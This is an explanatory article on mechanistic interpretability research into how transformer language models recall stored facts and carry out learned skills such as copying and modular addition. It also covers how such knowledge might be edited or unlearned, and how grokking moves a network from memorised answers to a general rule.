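# Do language models store facts and skills in different circuits, and can each be edited or removed?

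## What counts as a fact and what counts as a skill inside a language model?

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word, or fragment of a word, that might come next. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it transforms its input, so that it assigns high probabilities to the words that actually came next in a very large body of text. A trained model can recall a fact, such as completing "The official language of France is" with "French", and it can also apply a skill, such as adding two numbers or continuing a pattern that appears for the first time in the prompt. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies the computations inside neural networks, have asked whether these two abilities depend on different mechanisms. The answer matters to developers, who may want to correct an outdated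 fact, or delete private data or a dangerous ability, without changing anything else in the model.

Here, a *fact* is an association that a model has to store because no rule can produce it, such as which sport an athlete plays. A *skill* is a procedure that gives correct outputs on inputs the model didn't see in training, such as modular addition (addition that wraps around, like the hours on a clock) or logical inference.

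### From tokens to output scores

Most current language models are transformers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the route from text to prediction, which comes down to five steps:

1. The model's software cuts the text into *tokens*, and a table turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers.
2. That vector starts the *residual stream* at its position, a running vector that every layer reads from and adds to.
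3. *Attention heads* move information between positions. At each position a head gives a weight to that position and every earlier one, takes the weighted sum of their vectors, transforms it and adds the result to the current stream.
4. An *MLP layer* works on one position at a time. It expands the vector into a wide layer of neurons, passes each neuron's value through a nonlinear function, and adds a projection of the result back to the stream.
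5. After the last layer, an output table converts the final vector into one score per token in the vocabulary, and a standard function turns the scores into probabilities.

Steps 3 and 4 repeat in every layer. In symbols, leaving out a rescaling of the vector before each step, one layer computes

$$x_i' = x_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} a^h_{ij}\, x_j W^h_{OV}, \qquad x_i'' = x_i' + g(x_i' W_{in})\, W_{out}.$$

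Here $a^h_{ij}$ is the weight that head $h$ at position $i$ gives to position $j$, the matrix $W^h_{OV}$ determines what the head moves from $j$ to $i$, and $g$ is the nonlinear function.

In the sentence about France, the model makes its prediction at the last token, "is". The vector there starts with no information about France, and MLP layers cannot move information between positions, so at least one attention head has to bring it over. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), who set out the residual-stream view in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, point out that what one layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it. Since the final vector is a sum, the score for "French" is also a sum, with one term for each head, one for each MLP layer and one for the original token vector. Researchers can therefore measure how much each component directly adds to an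 answer's score, although a component may also act indirectly, by changing what later layers receive.

Even a transformer with no layers would store some information, though it could only map the current token to the next one. Elhage and colleagues found that this direct path, from input table to output table, seems to hold associations that no general rule of grammar covers, such as "Obama" after "Barack". This is a reason not to assume from the outset that every fact sits in one type of component.

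### Circuits, and the tools for finding them

A *circuit* is a subset of a model's components and connections that together produce a particular behaviour. In *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues extracted a circuit for the sentence about France from GPT-2 Medium, a small, widely studied model. They cut the connections between components one at a time, measured how much the probability of the right answer fell, and discarded the connections whose removal made little difference.

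Researchers call this kind of cutting *ablation*. They switch off a component, connection or weight direction to see what the model loses. For example, they might set a single head's output to zero and check whether the model still answers "French". Ferrando and colleagues give two reasons to be careful with ablation. Zeroing a component can push the network into states that never arise in normal use, so many researchers substitute the component's average output. Later components may also compensate for the missing one, which is called self-repair, so an ablation that changes nothing does not prove that the component was unused.

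*Activation patching* replaces an internal activation with the one from another input. Suppose a researcher takes an MLP layer's output from a run where the model answers "France" and puts it into a run where the model would have answered "Italy". If the answer changes to "France", that output carried information that decided the answer. Patching therefore tests for causation, while observing activations would show only correlation.

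All of these methods need some unit to switch off or swap, and *superposition* makes that unit hard to choose. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines superposition as a network representing more features than it has dimensions, where a feature is some property of the input, such as "is written in French". *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which red, green and blue are three arrows at equal angles in a plane, at $(1, 0)$, $(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$ and $(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$. Because three features share two dimensions, a dark red and a medium salmon land on the same point, $(\tfrac13, 0)$. If every colour mixes at most two of the three, each point matches only one colour. Networks can similarly fit more features than they have dimensions because most features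 are absent from any given input.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated superposition in small artificial networks, but states that it is unclear how much carries over to real ones. Still, single neurons and attention heads in real networks do respond to several unrelated things. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) conclude that neurons, heads and layers are not a network's natural parts. If they are right, an experiment to find which heads store facts may be dividing the network into the wrong parts.

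### Telling a fact from a skill

In principle, we can tell a fact from a skill by withholding some examples during training and testing whether the others help the model with them. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind, in a series of posts on how language models recall facts, call a task pure memorisation when seen examples give no help with new ones beyond base rates. For example, learning that LeBron James plays for the Los Angeles Lakers does not help a model work out which team Donovan Mitchell plays for. Modular addition counts as a skill because enough worked sums determine the rule for all the rest.

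Many tasks fall between the two. English plurals usually add "s", but that rule doesn't produce "children" from "child", so a model that gets every plural right must combine a rule with a list of exceptions. The Google DeepMind team call this memorisation with rules of thumb. They acknowledge that their main example, recalling which sport an athlete plays, is slightly like this, because the last token of a name alone predicts the sport somewhat better than an uninformed guess.

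Multiplication is harder to classify. It follows a rule, so by the definition above, a model that correctly multiplies unseen numbers has a skill. But a model can also answer "7 × 8" from memory, as it would a question about an athlete, and the answer looks the same either way. When Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) damaged a model's arithmetic in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, they could not tell whether they had erased memorized sums or disrupted a delicate calculation. A model may not use the rule even when the task has one, so finding out requires testing the model on unseen inputs or examining its internal workings.

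A task that looks like a skill can also depend on stored facts. Yao and colleagues count the first letter of a word as a kind of "knowledge", alongside capital cities. A person reading the word can find its first letter with a trivial rule, but a transformer receives each token as an entry in a table rather than as a row of letters, so it may well have to store the spelling.

### Four kinds of behaviour

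Most of the experiments on this question compare some of four behaviours: verbatim memorisation, fact recall, arithmetic and logical inference.

*Verbatim memorisation* means reproducing a passage of training text word for word. The usual test is to give the model the opening of a passage and check whether it continues with the exact original. *Fact recall* means producing the right information without needing the original wording. Merullo and colleagues describe "Paris is the capital of France" as memorised because it is a specific piece of information, but general because it doesn't depend on any particular sentence.

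A model can repeat a fact word for word and still fail to answer a rephrased question about it. In an experiment from *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026), a model was trained on new facts until it could repeat all of them word for word, but it answered half of the rephrased questions correctly. In a larger model, accuracy on rephrased questions was 0.78 when training and test shared a bare question-and-answer layout, and 0.30 when the same questions were formatted as a chat. The training had mostly taught the model to complete a certain kind of text. Even well-learned facts have similar limits. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites earlier work in which models trained on "A is B" failed to learn "B is A". It also finds that recalling a fact and recognising it as true emerge at different points in training.

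A test of fact recall also has to keep the answer out of the prompt. Closed-book questions leave the model with only its weights, while open-book questions supply a text that contains the answer, so the model can succeed by copying. When the prompt contradicts what the model has memorised, the model may answer from either source. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested such conflicts on 31 models, using world capitals and other relations, and found that the phrasing of the question alone could shift reliance on memory by as much as 80 percentage points. Comparisons between recall and reasoning should therefore control for wording.

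*Arithmetic* has exact answers and a general rule, and it has the ambiguity described above. *Logical inference* draws a conclusion from premises, and the prompt can supply all of them. For example, a model needs no information about the world to evaluate "False or not True". It may still rely on remembered rules of logic, so even this end of the range may involve memory.

*Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) argues that behavioural results give a reason to separate recall from reasoning but do not establish anything about how the network represents either.

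### Three claims that are easy to run together

"Facts and skills are stored differently" could mean at least three things, and evidence for one often gets quoted in support of another.

The *components claim* is that facts and skills depend on different attention heads, MLP layers or neurons. Supporting it requires showing that switching off one set of components lowers fact recall but not reasoning, that switching off another set lowers reasoning but not fact recall, and that switching off a random set of the same size has little effect on either. If only one of the first two results holds, the affected task might simply be more fragile. Finding that facts depend on certain MLP layers is even weaker evidence, since skills may depend on the same layers.

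The prompts also need to be matched. In *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025) build each pair of prompts from a single fact. One prompt asks for the capital of France. The other states that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe, then asks which continent Paris is in. This design is sensible, but it doesn't fully separate recall from reasoning, because a model may simply remember that Paris is in Europe.

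The *directions claim* can be true even if facts and skills share every component. A weight matrix $W$ is a sum of simple pieces, $W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\, u_i v_j^\top$, each of which responds to one pattern $v_j$ in the incoming vector and adds one pattern $u_i$ to the output, with strength $C_{ij}$. Two tasks can use different pieces of the same MLP layer. To support the claim, a researcher has to remove a group of pieces and show that performance falls on one kind of task but holds steady on the other. The tasks that get worse should also be those whose activations ran strongly through the removed pieces; otherwise the damage may be generic. Merullo and colleagues report a split along these lines after sorting the pieces by loss curvature, which measures how sharply the model's error rises when the weights move in a given direction.

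The *readability claim* is that a person could follow the steps by which a model carries out a skill, but not those by which it looks up a fact. This can be true even when researchers know where the lookup happens. The Google DeepMind team isolated five MLP layers that look up athletes' sports but could not explain how the layers do it. The team then argued that pure memorisation has no meaningful intermediate steps to find.

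Good evidence for a skill would be a description of the intermediate steps that correctly predicts the model's answers on new inputs and the effect of altering each step. Showing that no such description exists is much harder, because a failure to find one can always reflect poor tools. It requires either an argument about the task itself or networks whose stored facts are random by construction, so that no hidden rule of thumb can produce the answers.

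### Changing and removing

Changing a fact means making the model give a new answer in place of the old one. Researchers judge such an edit by its *generality* (whether it holds for every phrasing and case it should cover) and its *locality* (whether it leaves everything else unchanged). If a model is edited to give a different official language for France, it should give that answer however the question is phrased, and it should still give the right language for Spain. Changing a skill would mean altering the procedure, such as making a model that adds on a twelve-hour clock switch to a ten-hour clock for all pairs of numbers.

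To *remove* a fact or a skill, which researchers call *unlearning*, means leaving the model without it, and this requires a different test. A new answer to one question does not show that the old association has gone, because it may come back when the question is reworded. When Merullo and colleagues tried to suppress memorised passages, they checked for outputs that matched at least three quarters of the original as well as exact repetition, since a model that reproduces a passage with a few words changed has hardly forgotten it.

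The skills a model keeps also make facts difficult to remove. Suppose a developer deletes the association between Paris and Europe, but the model still stores the facts that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe. If the model can still draw inferences, it can derive the deleted fact from those two.

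## How does a model look up a stored fact?

Given the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", GPT-2 answers "Apple". Researchers divide a prompt like this into a *subject* ("Beats Music") and a *relation* ("is owned by"), and call the answer an *attribute* of the subject. As in the example about France, attention heads have to bring information about the subject to the last token, here "by". They can't carry anything back from "is owned by" to "Music", so what the model looks up at "Music" can't depend on which relation follows.

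### Three steps from "Beats Music" to "Apple"

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced the route in a 48-layer version of GPT-2 and in GPT-J, a 28-layer model. They used about 1,200 prompts per model, all of which the model completed correctly. Their account has three steps:

1. Early MLP layers add many attributes of Beats Music to the vector at "Music", the subject's last token.
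2. Attention heads carry the relation to "by".
3. In later layers, attention heads at "by" use the relation to extract one attribute, "Apple", from the vector at "Music".

To test the first step, they ran the vector at the subject's last token through the model's output table, as though it were the final vector, and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For "Iron Man" these included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". They then counted how many of the 50 appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. The share came close to 50% in the later layers, compared with about 4% for the average of the subject's raw token vectors in GPT-2. Zeroing ten consecutive early MLP layers at that position cut the share by about 88%, while zeroing attention layers cut it by less than 30%. The measure is rough because the output table fits the last layer's vectors and only approximately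 reads earlier ones. Still, a difference this large is hard to explain unless the early MLP layers supply most of the information about the subject.

For the second step, they stopped the last token from attending to chosen tokens across nine consecutive layers in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. Blocking the relation tokens lowered the answer's probability by 35–45%, and blocking the subject tokens lowered it by up to 60%. The relation mattered in earlier layers than the subject did, so it reaches the last token first. Part of the 60% drop is unrelated to the subject, because these models do worse whenever the last token can't attend to the first token of the prompt, whatever that token is. When they left that link open, the largest drop was 40%.

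The evidence for the third step comes from what attention layers add at the last token. On 68% of the prompts given to GPT-2, at least one attention layer added a vector whose top-scoring token was the model's eventual answer. MLP layers did so on 31%. The attention layers' rate fell to 30% when the last token couldn't attend to the subject. The heads also did more than copy, since the right attribute ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector but first in the attention layer's output. Replacing the subject's vector with its version from an early layer, before the MLP layers had filled it with attributes, cut the rate of successful extraction by up to half.

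About a third of GPT-2's prompts showed no such extraction by attention, so the third step is the usual route but not the only one. Attention heads also store some facts themselves, so even in GPT-2 and GPT-J they do more than move facts stored in MLP layers. In 30% of GPT-2's successful extractions, and 39% of GPT-J's, the weights of some head mapped one of the subject's tokens directly to the answer. For example, one head in layer 37 of GPT-2 maps "iPod" to "Apple".

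### An MLP layer as a key-value memory

The first step requires MLP layers to turn "Beats Music" into a set of associations. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, had already proposed how a layer could do this ("feed-forward layer" is another name for an MLP layer). Each neuron has two sets of weights. The first set, its *key* $k_i$, determines which inputs activate the neuron. The second set, its *value* $v_i$, is the vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream when it is active. In the notation used earlier, $k_i$ is a column of $W_{in}$ and $v_i$ is the matching row of $W_{out}$, so the layer computes

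$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i g(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i .$$

The dot product $x \cdot k_i$ measures how well the input matches the key, and the nonlinear function $g$ turns the match into a strength. A common choice of $g$ leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still uses this formula, with constant terms added.

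Suppose a layer has two neurons, and the input vector is $x = (2, 1)$, where the first number measures "technology" and the second "music". Let the keys be $k_1 = (1, 0)$ and $k_2 = (0, 2)$. To keep the arithmetic short, write each value as the amount it adds to the scores of three words:

| | Match with input | Apple | Google | Spotify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 (technology) | 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
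| Neuron 2 (music) | 2 × 0 + 1 × 2 = 2 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Layer output | | 2×2 + 2×2 = **8** | 2×3 + 2×0 = **6** | 2×0 + 2×3 = **6** |

The layer scores "Apple" highest, although neuron 1 alone scores "Google" highest and neuron 2 alone scores "Spotify" highest. Switching off neuron 2 leaves "Apple" with 4, "Google" with 6 and "Spotify" with 0, so "Google" wins. Switching off neuron 1 makes "Spotify" win. An ablation experiment would therefore make both neurons look essential to "Apple", although neither stores it.

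Real layers behave much like this. Geva, Schuster and colleagues studied a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons per layer. They collected the 25 pieces of training text that most strongly activated each of 160 neurons and asked graduate students to look for patterns in each set. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron. The patterns were mostly superficial in lower layers, such as text ending in "substitutes", and more often concerned a topic in upper layers, such as television shows.

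The values were harder to interpret. In the upper layers, a value's top word matched the next word of the neuron's strongest example for up to 3.5% of neurons. Random guessing would give 0.0004%, so the link is real, but most neurons didn't show it. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons, so the layer's output was a blend of hundreds of values, not a single entry like the result of an ordinary database lookup. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top word differed from the top word of every neuron in it, as in the table above.

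These experiments concerned patterns in text rather than facts. Geva, Bastings and colleagues found a more direct example for the Beats Music prompt. A neuron in layer 20 of GPT-2 contributes strongly to the vector at "Music", and its value favours "Technologies", "Apple", "iPod" and "iOS". This value looks like part of the answer, although it would also suit many other questions about consumer electronics. They found the neuron by looking through examples by hand and didn't measure how common such neurons are.

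Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, made the stronger claim that a fact can be traced to individual neurons. They scored neurons by how much each contributed to filling in the blank in a factual sentence, and called the highest-scoring ones *knowledge neurons*. Suppressing these neurons weakened the model's recall of the fact, and amplifying them strengthened it. In two preliminary case studies, they tried to update or erase facts by changing the neurons. If each fact were stored in only a few neurons, a developer could correct or delete it with very little damage elsewhere.

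### Several partial answers that add up

The three-step account doesn't explain how the heads at "by" select one attribute out of many. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2023) found that the models it studied mostly use a cruder method than having a head combine the subject and the relation to retrieve exactly the matching attribute.

They used 106 prompts covering ten relations, such as "The Colosseum is in the country of", mainly in a model called Pythia-2.8b. They measured how much each component added directly to a word's score, and split each head's contribution according to which tokens it came from. Four mechanisms emerged:

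- *Subject heads* attend to "Colosseum" and raise the scores of things associated with it, such as "Italy" and "Rome". They do this largely regardless of the question. When the prompt asks which country Michael Jordan is from, a subject head still raises "basketball".
- *Relation heads* attend to "country" and raise the scores of many countries, whatever the subject is.
- *Mixed heads* attend to both and do both jobs.
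- *MLP layers* at the last token also raise the scores of many countries, without favouring the right one.

"Italy" scores highest because it is the word that both kinds of contribution raise. This also fits the model's second and third choices for the Colosseum prompt, which were "Albania", a country with no connection to the Colosseum, and "Rome", which isn't a country. Excluding a few components that lowered the right answer's score, the four mechanisms supplied 18%, 24%, 27% and 30% of that score, in the order listed. Removing any one mechanism's direct contribution made the model's predictions worse for every relation tested, though by very different amounts.

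Chughtai and colleagues explain additive recall with the toy problem of deciding whether a number is divisible by 6. One circuit adds 1 to the score for "yes" if the number is even, and another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3. The score for "no" is always 1.5. Only multiples of 6 score 2 for "yes", which is more than the score for "no". Neither circuit can do the task alone, and no part of the system contains a list of multiples of 6.

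In the additive picture, part of the support for "Italy" as the Colosseum's country comes from heads that raise the score of "Italy" for every question about countries. A developer can't remove that part without affecting questions about other landmarks. The part specific to the Colosseum comes from the attributes at the subject's last token, which several heads read. If the model stored the fact as a single record instead, changing the entry for the Colosseum's country would change only that answer.

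This changes the third step of the account by Geva, Bastings and colleagues, in which heads use the relation to query the subject. Chughtai and colleagues found only a handful of heads whose attention to the subject depended on the relation, all involving countries. The mechanism may also vary with model size. In the larger Pythia-6.9b, some relation heads favoured the right answer because earlier heads had copied information about the subject onto the relation tokens. When the researchers blocked that copying, the main head they examined again boosted the same list of sports for every athlete. Their dataset was small and they concede that the boundary of the mixed group is fuzzy, so the percentages mainly suggest that all four mechanisms matter.

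### Knowledge circuits

If recall depends on many cooperating parts, it makes sense to look for the whole circuit. Yao and colleagues did this for the prompt "The official language of France is" and called the result a *knowledge circuit*. One head in layer 14 attends to the relation and produces words like "language". Another head in the same layer attends to "France", and its output already contains "French". The MLP in layer 17 combines these and other inputs, and "French" is the top candidate from there on.

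Each circuit covered one type of fact, such as countries and their languages, and kept less than 10% of the model's connections. They tested each circuit by running it alone, with every other connection set to zero. They used a lenient standard, counting an answer as correct if it was among the ten highest-scoring tokens. On the facts used to build the circuits, the full model scored 0.98 on average and the circuits scored 0.73. Random circuits of the same size scored zero on test facts, so the choice of connections mattered.

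Scores varied widely around the average. The circuit for capital cities scored 1.00 on the facts used to build it, while the one for the colour of the inside of a fruit scored 0.20. On new facts about countries and languages, the full model scored 0.16 and the circuit scored 0.75. Yao and colleagues suggest that the circuit does better because it leaves out components that add noise. That may be right, but a circuit that scores so much higher than the model is not reproducing the model's normal behaviour.

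Circuits can help explain why a model gets a fact wrong. For the prompt "The official currency of Malaysia is called", both "Ringgit" and "Malaysian" build up in the earlier layers, but an attention head then passes on "Malaysian", so the model answers wrongly even though it has the fact available. A wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that a model has lost a fact, even after an attempt to delete it.

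### More than one path to the same fact

If a small circuit works on its own, its connections are enough, but other sets of connections might be enough too. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) looked for such alternatives in two more recent models, Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers). For each model, they used 2,000 prompts that the model answered correctly, and they focused on the first of the three steps, in which the subject's vectors come to hold the attribute.

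Their first intervention, *lock*, finds the layer where the computation at the subject's name ends. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they copied the vectors at "Angela Merkel" from one layer into every later layer, which prevented further processing there. The earliest layer they could copy from with the model still answering "German" marks the end of the computation. On average, this was layer 4.6 in Llama and layer 8.0 in Qwen.

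The second intervention, *isolate*, finds which layers up to that point are needed to produce the answer. The researchers fed Merkel's vectors only through a chosen set of layers, passing the output of each straight to the next. The skipped layers received vectors from another prompt, "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is", whose answer is "English". In their illustration, jumping from the input straight to layer 5 changes the model's answer to "English", so the jump skips something necessary. Jumping to layer 4 preserves "German", and so does then jumping from layer 4 to layer 8. Always taking the longest jump that works produces a short list of layers, which they call a *path*.

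| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average path length, counting the input vectors | 5.9 | 8.0 |
| Paths that skip at least one layer | 33% | 79% |
| Prompts with a different, alternative path | 80% | 83% |
| Average length of alternative paths | 9.5 | 10.5 |
| Average layer at which alternative paths end | 13.9 | 18.1 |

Nearly every fact needed more than one layer, which supports the word "distributed" in the title. "Non-contiguous" fits Qwen better than Llama, where two thirds of the main paths skipped no layers. When the search no longer had to finish by the layer that *lock* had identified, it usually found an alternative path, a second set of layers that also produced the right answer. For about a third of prompts, joining the beginning of one path to the end of the other still produced the right answer.

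Feeding conflicting information into the skipped layers might have distorted these results, so Hochman and colleagues repeated the search, giving each skipped layer a copy of an earlier Merkel vector instead. Path lengths hardly changed, but the alternative paths ended about three or four layers later, so their exact position depends on the method. A more serious limitation, which the researchers acknowledge, is that the model may not use the alternative paths in normal operation. The experiment shows only that later layers can supply the attribute when an intervention bypasses the usual ones.

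### What survives of the three steps and of knowledge neurons

Results from both newer models support the location and timing of the first step. The attribute was available at the subject's tokens by an early or middle layer, and overwriting those tokens' vectors from that layer on destroyed the answer in over 99% of cases. But those vectors were often not enough. When Hochman and colleagues gave the later layers only the finished vectors and gave the earlier layers another subject's data, Llama failed on 45% of prompts and Qwen on 56%. In those cases, later tokens probably needed something they normally pick up from the subject's earlier vectors. So the model doesn't always complete the subject's list of attributes before reading from it.

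The role of MLP layers in that step may depend on the type of model. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms that early MLP layers are central in GPT-type models, but finds that Qwen-type models store factual associations more in attention. Hochman and colleagues can't settle this because they tested whole layers, which contain both attention and MLPs. For the components claim, this means that a result about where GPT-2 stores facts may not hold for another family of models.

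The idea of knowledge neurons holds only in a weaker form, which is that changing certain neurons changes how strongly a model recalls a fact. Researchers still look for such neurons. *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) compares several ways of choosing them in models that handle images as well as text. The method that disturbed other knowledge least was less effective at suppressing the target knowledge.

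The evidence that a neuron affects a fact doesn't show that the neuron stores it. In the two-neuron example, both neurons passed the first test, but neither stored the answer. Yao and colleagues cite earlier work, including *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), as proposing that different types of knowledge often occupy the same areas of a model. That would also make it unlikely that a neuron belongs to a single fact. Hochman and colleagues didn't test neurons, but if a fact usually needs several layers, no neuron in one layer can hold all of it. If another path can take over, suppressing the neurons on the usual path may hide a fact without removing it.

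## How does a model carry out a learned skill?

Given "Captain Zorbley waved. Captain", a language model can predict "Zorbley" even if that name never appeared in its training text. To do this, it needs a procedure that finds the earlier "Captain" and copies what came next, because it can't look up the name the way it looks up the owner of Beats Music.

### Copying with two attention heads

Elhage and colleagues described how two attention heads can do this together. If each word is one token, the steps are:

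1. In an early layer, a *previous-token head* at "Zorbley" attends to the token before it. It adds a mark to the residual stream at "Zorbley", recording that the preceding token was "Captain".
2. In a later layer, an *induction head* at the second "Captain" gives most of its attention to the position whose mark matches the current token. That position is "Zorbley".
3. The induction head copies "Zorbley" to the current position and raises its score as the next token.

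The circuit needs at least two layers, because the induction head can only match marks that a head in an earlier layer has written. Neither head stores anything about Zorbley, and together they work for any pair of tokens. A table of token pairs, like the one that puts "Obama" after "Barack", would need up to 2.5 billion entries to cover a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and it would still fail when the prompt pairs two words in a new way.

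Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Skill Path* that the usual methods for finding circuits also pick up effects unrelated to the skill being studied. They instead isolate a single chain of components for each of three skills: attending to the previous token, induction, and learning from examples in the prompt.

### Adding numbers by adding angles

Modular addition requires calculation as well as copying. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours, then worked out its algorithm from the weights. The same algorithm on a 12-hour clock adds 9 and 5 like this:

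1. Each number becomes an angle, at 30° per hour, so 9 becomes 270° and 5 becomes 150°.
2. The angles add up to 420°, which is one full turn plus 60°.
3. Each possible answer $c$ gets the score $\cos(60° - 30° \times c)$. The score peaks at $c = 2$, where the difference is zero.

The network has no built-in operation for adding angles. Its input table stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, and the attention and MLP layers combine them using the identity

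$$\cos(A + B) = \cos A \cos B - \sin A \sin B$$

and a similar one for the sine. With $A = 270°$ and $B = 150°$, this gives $0 \times (-0.87) - (-1) \times 0.5 = 0.5$, which is the cosine of 60°.

A lookup table for the 12-hour clock would have 144 entries, one for each ordered pair of numbers, and knowing the entry for 9 + 5 wouldn't help with 9 + 6. The rule needs only an angle for each of the 12 numbers and one procedure for combining them. For the 113-hour clock, the table would have 12,769 entries. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of these pairs, and it then answered nearly all the others correctly.

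With a single clock, the right answer scores only slightly higher than its neighbours. In the example above, the right answer, 2, scores 1, while 1 and 3 each score 0.87. The network widens this gap by adding the scores from several clocks that run at different speeds. The table below adds a second clock that turns five times as fast, at 150° per hour.

| Possible answer to 9 + 5 | Slow clock | Fast clock | Total |
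|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| **2** | 1 | 1 | **2** |
| 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The right answer now leads its closest rivals (4 and 12) by 1 instead of 0.13. The 113-hour network used five speeds, or *frequencies*, which were 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times the basic one. Its score for answer $c$ was approximately

$$\sum_{k} \alpha_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a + b - c)}{113}\right),$$

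where $k$ runs over the five frequencies and $\alpha_k$ is the strength of each. This formula accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores.

Ablations support the explanation. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores made the network's predicted probabilities much less accurate, while removing everything except those five cut its error by 70%. When Nanda and colleagues replaced 433 of the 512 MLP neurons with simple formulas, each using a single frequency, the error rose by only 3% and the network gave as many right answers as before. The explanation therefore predicts both the network's answers and the effect of altering its steps, which makes this skill readable in the sense set out earlier.

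Small transformers don't always learn this "clock" algorithm. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) summarises earlier work that found an alternative called "pizza" and showed that one network can run several algorithms in parallel. As with the alternative paths to a fact, disabling one algorithm might not remove the skill. The clock algorithm also appears outside text models. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric identities in an image-generating model that had learned to add numbers shown as pictures.

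Modular multiplication at first seemed to lack such a tidy explanation. Networks learned it, but earlier analyses found that they used every frequency instead of a few. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that those analyses used frequencies suited to addition, and that a different set reveals a simple method. The network turns multiplication into addition by working with exponents. On a 7-hour clock, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3:

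| Number | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent of 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Modulo 7, 6 is the third power of 3 and 4 is the fourth, so 6 and 4 can be multiplied by adding the exponents 3 and 4 to get 7. The powers repeat after six steps, so the seventh power equals the first, and the answer is 3. Ordinary multiplication gives the same answer, since 24 is 3 more than 21, a multiple of 7. This case is a reason for caution about the readability claim, because a computation that looked unreadable needed a different mathematical description.

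### From memorised answers to a rule

The network that learned modular addition soon memorised every training pair, but did poorly on unseen pairs until it had gone through the training data about 10,000 times. Its accuracy on unseen pairs then rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement *grokking*.

To see what was happening before the jump, Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies from the network's scores at different points in training and measured the error on the training pairs. They identified three phases:

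- **Memorisation** (up to about 1,400 passes through the data). The network learned the training answers without using the five frequencies.
- **Circuit formation** (1,400 to 9,400 passes). Removing the frequencies did more and more damage, even though the network's ordinary performance barely changed. It was coming to rely on the rule for pairs that it had already memorised.
- **Cleanup** (9,400 to 14,000 passes). The memorised answers faded, and performance on unseen pairs improved suddenly.

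The network had therefore learned the rule well before the jump. For a while, it contained both a partial table and a procedure that could replace the table.

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain why the rule wins. Their networks train with *weight decay*, a penalty for large weights, so training minimises

$$\text{error on the training data} + \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2,$$

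where $\theta$ is the list of all the weights and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. Once every training answer is right, the network can still reduce its error by becoming more confident, which usually requires larger weights. A circuit is more *efficient* if it produces the same confidence with smaller weights, and training gradually shifts towards the more efficient circuit.

Memorising takes more of a network's resources with each example, but the rule doesn't. Suppose that memorising takes one unit per example and the rule takes 50 units in total. Memorising then needs fewer units for 20 examples, but the rule needs far fewer for 1,000. Even then, the network may memorise first because the rule takes longer to learn. The dataset size at which both need the same amount, here 50 examples, is the *critical dataset size*. Random facts have no rule to switch to, so the resources needed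 keep growing with each fact.

Varma and colleagues tested memorisation and the trigonometric rule separately. They trained some networks on sums with random answers, which the networks could only memorise. As the number of examples grew, these networks needed larger weights to reach the same confidence, while networks that used the rule did not.

The theory also predicted a behaviour that Varma and colleagues had not seen reported before, which they call *ungrokking*. If a network that has learned the rule continues training on a dataset below the critical size, memorising becomes more efficient than using the rule, and the network should lose the rule. In their experiments, accuracy on unseen pairs fell from 100% to nearly zero when the smaller dataset was below a sharp size threshold. As predicted, the strength of the weight decay did not affect the final accuracy. Every example in the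 smaller dataset was correct and came from the original data, so a network can lose a skill without learning anything that contradicts it.

Near the critical size, a network can also learn a mixture of both circuits. In 200 training runs on modular addition, at least six clearly settled at middling accuracy on unseen pairs, and one of them reached 83%.

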